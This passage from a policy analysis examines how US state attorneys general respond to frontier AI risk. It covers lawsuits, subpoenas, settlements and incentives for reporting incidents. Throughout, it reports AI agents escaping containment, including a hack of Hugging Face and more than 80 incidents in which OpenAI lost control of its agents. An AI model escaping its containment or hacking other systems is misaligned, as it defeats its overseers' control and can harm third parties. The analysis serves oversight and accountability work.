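| California's lawsuit | Yes | Yes | Not yet | Partly |
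| Keeping Human Control of AI Act | Yes | Only if it passes | Only if it passes | Yes |

OpenAI's restructuring comes closest, because California and Delaware bargained over who could stop a dangerous model, and the committee they protected has since asked for delays. But neither office has said it pressed OpenAI about its testing before the hack, so the case only partly passes the test of persistence. California's lawsuit does best on the test of information because it revealed that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times.

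The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint is the most discouraging case for safety advocates. It had a suitable statute, a written promise and a detailed accusation, and lacked only a victim. Bonta may be investigating it privately, but the contrast with the response to the hack is still sharp.

### Elections reward cases with victims

Elected officials tend to work on what voters complain about. *The Privacy Policymaking of State Attorneys General* (Citron, 2016), which draws on interviews with four attorneys general and staff from 13 states, reports that complaints often set their offices' privacy agenda. Illinois sought a stronger data-breach law after thousands of residents reported identity theft to the attorney general's office. Indiana received 14,000 complaints about unwanted calls in 2015 and made illegal telemarketing a priority. Hardly anyone will complain about an AI company's test environment,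 so complaints are unlikely to put it on an attorney general's agenda.

The subpoena that a coalition of states sent OpenAI in June 2026 fits this pattern. *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's list of the subpoena's topics, which include advertising, user engagement, health data, minors, seniors and sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. The list also includes "deep learning models", which could cover safety testing, but loss of control and catastrophic misuse are not listed. Ten weeks later, after the hack, Alabama sent OpenAI a subpoena that was mostly about loss of control.

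Elections don't explain everything the attorneys general did, however. Delaware's Kathy Jennings spent a year on a corporate restructuring that few voters would read about. California's lawsuit and Arizona's criminal investigation followed the November 2026 elections by about two weeks, too late to win votes in them.

An attorney general can also explain a risk to voters simply. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Read the California DOJ Weekly Newsletter* (2026), Bonta summed up the law behind his suit as "Don't do things that can hurt people without proper safeguards in place." Voters can agree with that without having met a victim. Elections probably explain which dangers an attorney general notices better than they explain what the office does next.

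### Laws that look for a consumer or an injury

Most of Florida's ten counts against OpenAI require an injury or concern the treatment of customers, and Alabama has struggled to connect the hack to its consumers. The difficulty varies by state. According to Citron, some consumer protection laws ban unfair practices without requiring proof of consumer harm, while others ban only deception. Where only deception is banned, an attorney general needs a misleading statement to bring a consumer case over a dangerous test.

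But attorneys general have used these laws to prevent harm. In 2000 a bankrupt toy retailer, Toysmart, wanted to sell customer data it had promised in its privacy policy not to share. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 44 attorneys general asked the court to stop the sale as a deceptive practice. The FTC then offered to allow a sale to a suitable buyer, but the attorneys general kept objecting because customers had not consented. The sale never went through, and the data were destroyed.

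Companies publish safety frameworks, like privacy policies, either voluntarily or under a statute, and may later find them inconvenient. The Toysmart case is therefore a reasonable model for enforcing a testing promise before anyone is hurt. Toysmart was an easier case, though, because the sale was a definite event and the people it threatened were customers on a list, while a model's escape might harm anyone or no one.

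Citron also gives a good reason for attorneys general to take cases without an injury. Courts often dismiss private lawsuits over leaked data because they consider the harm too speculative, which leaves public officials as the main enforcers. People who might suffer from an AI company's careless tests can likewise seldom sue over a risk, so if the attorney general also waits for an injury, nobody will act before one occurs.

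The law is therefore an obstacle in many states, but it cannot explain the silence over GPT-5.3-Codex, because SB 53 does not require a deceived consumer or an injury.

### Lawyers, budgets and technical staff

California has far more resources than the other states in these cases. The governor's proposed 2026-27 budget gave its Department of Justice, which Bonta runs, 6,093 positions and $691 million for legal services, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises the legislature. Most of those positions have nothing to do with AI. The California Attorney General lists eight staff lawyers on the complaint against OpenAI.

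In February 2026 Bonta said he was "beefing up" expertise through an AI oversight, accountability and regulation program, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). He had also told OpenAI that the state had an "ongoing interest" in its safety after the restructuring. It is unclear how many engineers or AI researchers the program employs. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69 (McNerney)* (2025) reports that SB 69, the stalled bill on AI expertise, would have required a designated team and that two policy committees had approved it with no votes against. The bill would also have made the attorney general publish a yearly report on the program, so outsiders could have seen whether it was growing.

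A specialist team would not cost much by California's standards. The department asked for $4.1 million to hire 16 people for antitrust cases, according to MLex's *Calif. DOJ requests $4.1m for 16 antitrust limited-term positions in 2026-27* (2026). That is about $256,000 per position. At that rate, ten AI specialists would cost about $2.6 million, or 0.4% of the legal services budget. Recruiting them would probably be harder than funding them, because AI companies can pay them much more.

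Smaller states have far fewer resources. When Citron studied them, Connecticut's privacy division had two full-time lawyers and three part-time staff, and Vermont relied on a nearby university and kept a computer science professor on retainer. These figures are ten years old and describe privacy work, so they don't show how many AI specialists either state has now. But Connecticut often led national investigations of data breaches, so a small office can do a lot if it specializes and other states help.

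Offices built their privacy expertise gradually, beginning with spam and telemarketing cases in the 1990s. Some later set up dedicated units and hired technologists. Money from a settlement with the retailer TJX helped train 44 lawyers from around the country. A working group of attorneys general's staff held monthly calls to compare cases, and states took turns leading investigations so that smaller offices could join cases they could not have handled alone.

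Frontier AI offices could copy much of this, including the use of settlement money. If the chatbot lawsuits bring in large sums, a small share could pay for training on how developers test and contain their models.

But three differences make frontier AI harder:

- State lawyers working on data security could follow the FTC, which one former Maryland official called the "mother ship" because of its technical knowledge. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests frontier models, but it doesn't bring consumer cases that states could imitate.
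- Outsiders can often check a company's data security themselves. Vermont and a local university offered businesses free tests for weaknesses in their systems. No professor can rerun the July test on a prototype that OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted.
- The offices had more than a decade to learn about privacy, while the most capable AI models change within months.

An office can also lose expertise when its attorney general leaves. Maryland's Doug Gansler set up an internet privacy unit, and its chief went into private practice when Gansler's term ended. OpenAI's regular meetings with Bonta's office could lose much of their value if his successor has nobody who knows what to ask.

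The shortage of experts is a good explanation for slow or poorly designed action. For example, the demand that OpenAI stop its hacking tests did not specify what proof would let them resume. The shortage is a weaker explanation for doing nothing, because an office can borrow expertise if the attorney general wants a case badly enough. Alabama wrote a probing subpoena within a month of OpenAI's announcement, and METR and Redwood Research were already examining the hack.

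### Penalties that come too late

Attorneys general usually punish conduct that has already happened, and the penalty may be small next to what a company gains by moving fast. Settlements can also cover future conduct, but under the usual informal agreement, a company that breaks its promise pays nothing unless the attorney general sues again and wins. Citron warns that companies may come to see such agreements as "paper tigers."

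A well-written settlement can do much more. Nolette (2016), in *Commandeering Federalism*, calls new codes of conduct "the ultimate prize" of suits against companies. He traces this approach to the $206 billion tobacco settlement of 1998, which set national rules for the industry without a vote in Congress. Attorneys general often start with an untested legal theory, and the defendant agrees to new duties rather than risk losing. Bonta's nuisance claim could work this way even if a judge never rules on it.

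The 2013 agreement over Google's Street View cars, which had collected data from private wireless networks while photographing streets, included such duties. Google paid 38 states and the District of Columbia only $7 million, but it also had to train its employees, put someone in charge of a privacy program, and write procedures for future incidents. An AI company could accept similar terms on containment, with an outside auditor checking its compliance.

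Citron recommends independent audits for privacy agreements and notes that Maryland and Iowa write theirs so that a breach brings an immediate penalty. Iowa is one of the states suing OpenAI over its testing, and the state's lawyers already know how to write a stronger settlement.

Settlements like these still begin after something has gone wrong. They are most useful against catastrophic risk when the first incident is small, as the Hugging Face hack was. An attorney general who secures better containment after an escape that injured nobody may prevent a much worse one.

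### Will companies report less?

Bonta's complaint uses the incident count OpenAI gave his office. Other developers might respond by counting fewer incidents, describing them vaguely, or saying nothing.

The evidence that this is happening is mixed. OpenAI kept disclosing incidents after the August letter and Alabama's subpoena. Anthropic and Meta also reported escapes, and no state is known to have sued them over it. But Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to give his investigators details of all its incidents. His lawsuit is too recent to show whether developers will publish less because of it.

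Companies might stay silent about an escape because reporting it could cost them more. Suppose an escape would bring a $1 million penalty if the attorney general learned of it, and outsiders would discover it one time in ten. Reporting the escape would cost the company $1 million, while staying silent would cost it $100,000 on average. The table, which also uses invented numbers, shows how a duty to report or credit for reporting would change this.

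| Rule | Cost of reporting | Average cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty and no credit | $1 million | $100,000 | Silence |
| Penalty cut by half for reporting | $500,000 | $100,000 | Silence |
| Penalty cut by 95% for reporting | $50,000 | $100,000 | Reporting |
| Duty to report, with an extra $1 million penalty for silence | $1 million | $200,000 | Silence |
| Same duty, and audits catch six in ten escapes | $1 million | $1.2 million | Reporting |
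| Same duty, audits catch three in ten, and reporting halves the penalty | $500,000 | $600,000 | Reporting |

Real companies also care about their reputations, and an attorney general doesn't have to seek the full penalty for every reported incident. But the table suggests that a duty to report does little unless someone can find out about unreported incidents, so Illinois's audits may matter as much as its 72-hour deadline.

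When reporting is mandatory rather than voluntary, honest companies don't suffer for telling the public more than their rivals do. Data-breach laws show how much mandatory reporting can help a small office. Vermont requires businesses to notify the attorney general within 14 days of discovering a breach. In July 2014 alone, the office contacted 31 companies, mostly national ones, to press for remedies after breaches, without having to wait for a scandal. A similar duty for AI would have to cover escapes that hurt nobody, which SB 53 and its counterparts mostly don't cover.

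An attorney general could promise lower penalties to a developer that promptly reports an escape and hands over its logs. The office could do this immediately, without a new law. US aviation has a similar arrangement. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA system can avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved an accident or a crime.

Giving companies credit for reporting has drawbacks. A careless company could report every escape and change nothing, so the promise of a lower penalty should never limit a court order to improve its testing. The promise would also bind only one attorney general's office. OpenAI would gain little from a lower penalty in California if Florida could use the same report to seek a full one.

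Attorneys general could also give credit by issuing closing letters, which tell a company that its practices comply with the law. Citron criticizes their reluctance to do so. A public letter closing an inquiry into a well-handled escape would give other developers an example to follow.

Mandatory reporting is the better foundation of the two remedies because it doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. Reduced penalties for prompt reports would make it work better, and states would need to agree on the reductions.

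### Fifty offices, one industry

Attorneys general of different parties might push for conflicting safety rules. The law review article *State Public-Law Litigation in an Age of Polarization* finds that attorneys general are fairly polarized. States are already making different requests in court. Iowa wants to suspend tests that Idaho would allow in secure environments.

A company can usually satisfy different requirements by following the strictest. They would conflict if one state stopped a test that another state's law effectively required. Suppose Iowa won an order suspending tests of a new OpenAI model, while SB 53 required the company to publish an assessment of the model's catastrophic risks at release. OpenAI might have to delay the release to obey both. Many safety advocates would welcome a delay, but a long one could leave the company less able to understand a model it was already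 using internally.

Citron considered a similar objection to privacy enforcement and found little evidence for it. States rarely investigated the same company separately, because they had limited resources and companies preferred to negotiate with states as a group. A Massachusetts official told her it was "an illusion" that all 50 attorneys general would pursue a company separately.

OpenAI's experience is less reassuring. Ten states have now sued the company in their own courts, although eight of them coordinated their suits. Several other attorneys general are investigating it. In *A view from DC*, a column for privacy professionals, Zweifel-Keegan sees "a new willingness to act quickly against AI developers."

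Settlements could bring the states back together. Nolette found that suits against companies were largely bipartisan, while suits against the federal government divided attorneys general by party. Bloomberg Government's *States versus Trump legal challenges poised to smash record* describes the same contrast and adds opioids and social media to the subjects that have united red and blue states. Nolette's explanation is partly financial. A company that settles must usually follow the new rules everywhere, so an attorney general who refuses to join gives up money while the company still has to follow the rules. Companies also want as many states as possible to sign.

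Nolette thinks this process produces too much uniformity, because it commits every state to one policy that legislators never approved. Dishman (2021), in *Settling Data Protection Law*, similarly describes how federal privacy settlements can work as regulations by changing company practices nationwide. So a strong settlement with OpenAI could set common rules on containment, though a weak one could undercut states that wanted stricter rules.

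Frontier AI doesn't fit Nolette's pattern perfectly. The August letter to OpenAI was entirely Republican, and the September appeal to Congress had one Republican signatory. Chatbot cases offer refunds and large penalties to share, but a case about containment may offer little money, so the financial reason Nolette gives for joining is weaker. Attorneys general also disagree about whether slowing an American developer would help China.

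Still, attorneys general from both parties have taken up loss of control. Lobbyists or a large employer might persuade one attorney general to drop a case, but persuading all 50 would be much harder. The greater danger may be a political backlash. *State Public-Law Litigation* warns that courts and other politicians may turn against state lawsuits that look bitterly partisan, and Congress could respond with broader preemption.

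### One hack and one unusual state

The eight cases overlap, so they provide less evidence than eight independent cases would. The Hugging Face hack led directly to three of them: the first response, the appeal to Congress and California's lawsuit. It also explains why the October chatbot suits asked for safer testing, and it probably made Bonta more willing to sponsor a bill. California took part in six of the eight cases.

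California is a poor guide to what other states will do. OpenAI is headquartered there, the state has the only frontier AI law in force, and its attorney general has far more lawyers than most others do.

Without the hack and California, the evidence that attorneys general look for catastrophic risks on their own would be very weak. It would consist of Delaware's part in the restructuring, the chatbot suits in their original form, and two state laws that have not taken effect.

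One state nevertheless can't explain the breadth of the response to the hack. Attorneys general from 38 states signed the August letter or the September appeal, and only Oklahoma's signed both. Nobody had been injured. Evidently, a documented attack on another company can be enough to interest an attorney general in loss of control, even without a death or a defrauded customer.

It may not be enough against every company, since OpenAI was already unpopular with many of these offices. With only one such attack to study, we can't tell how much that mattered.
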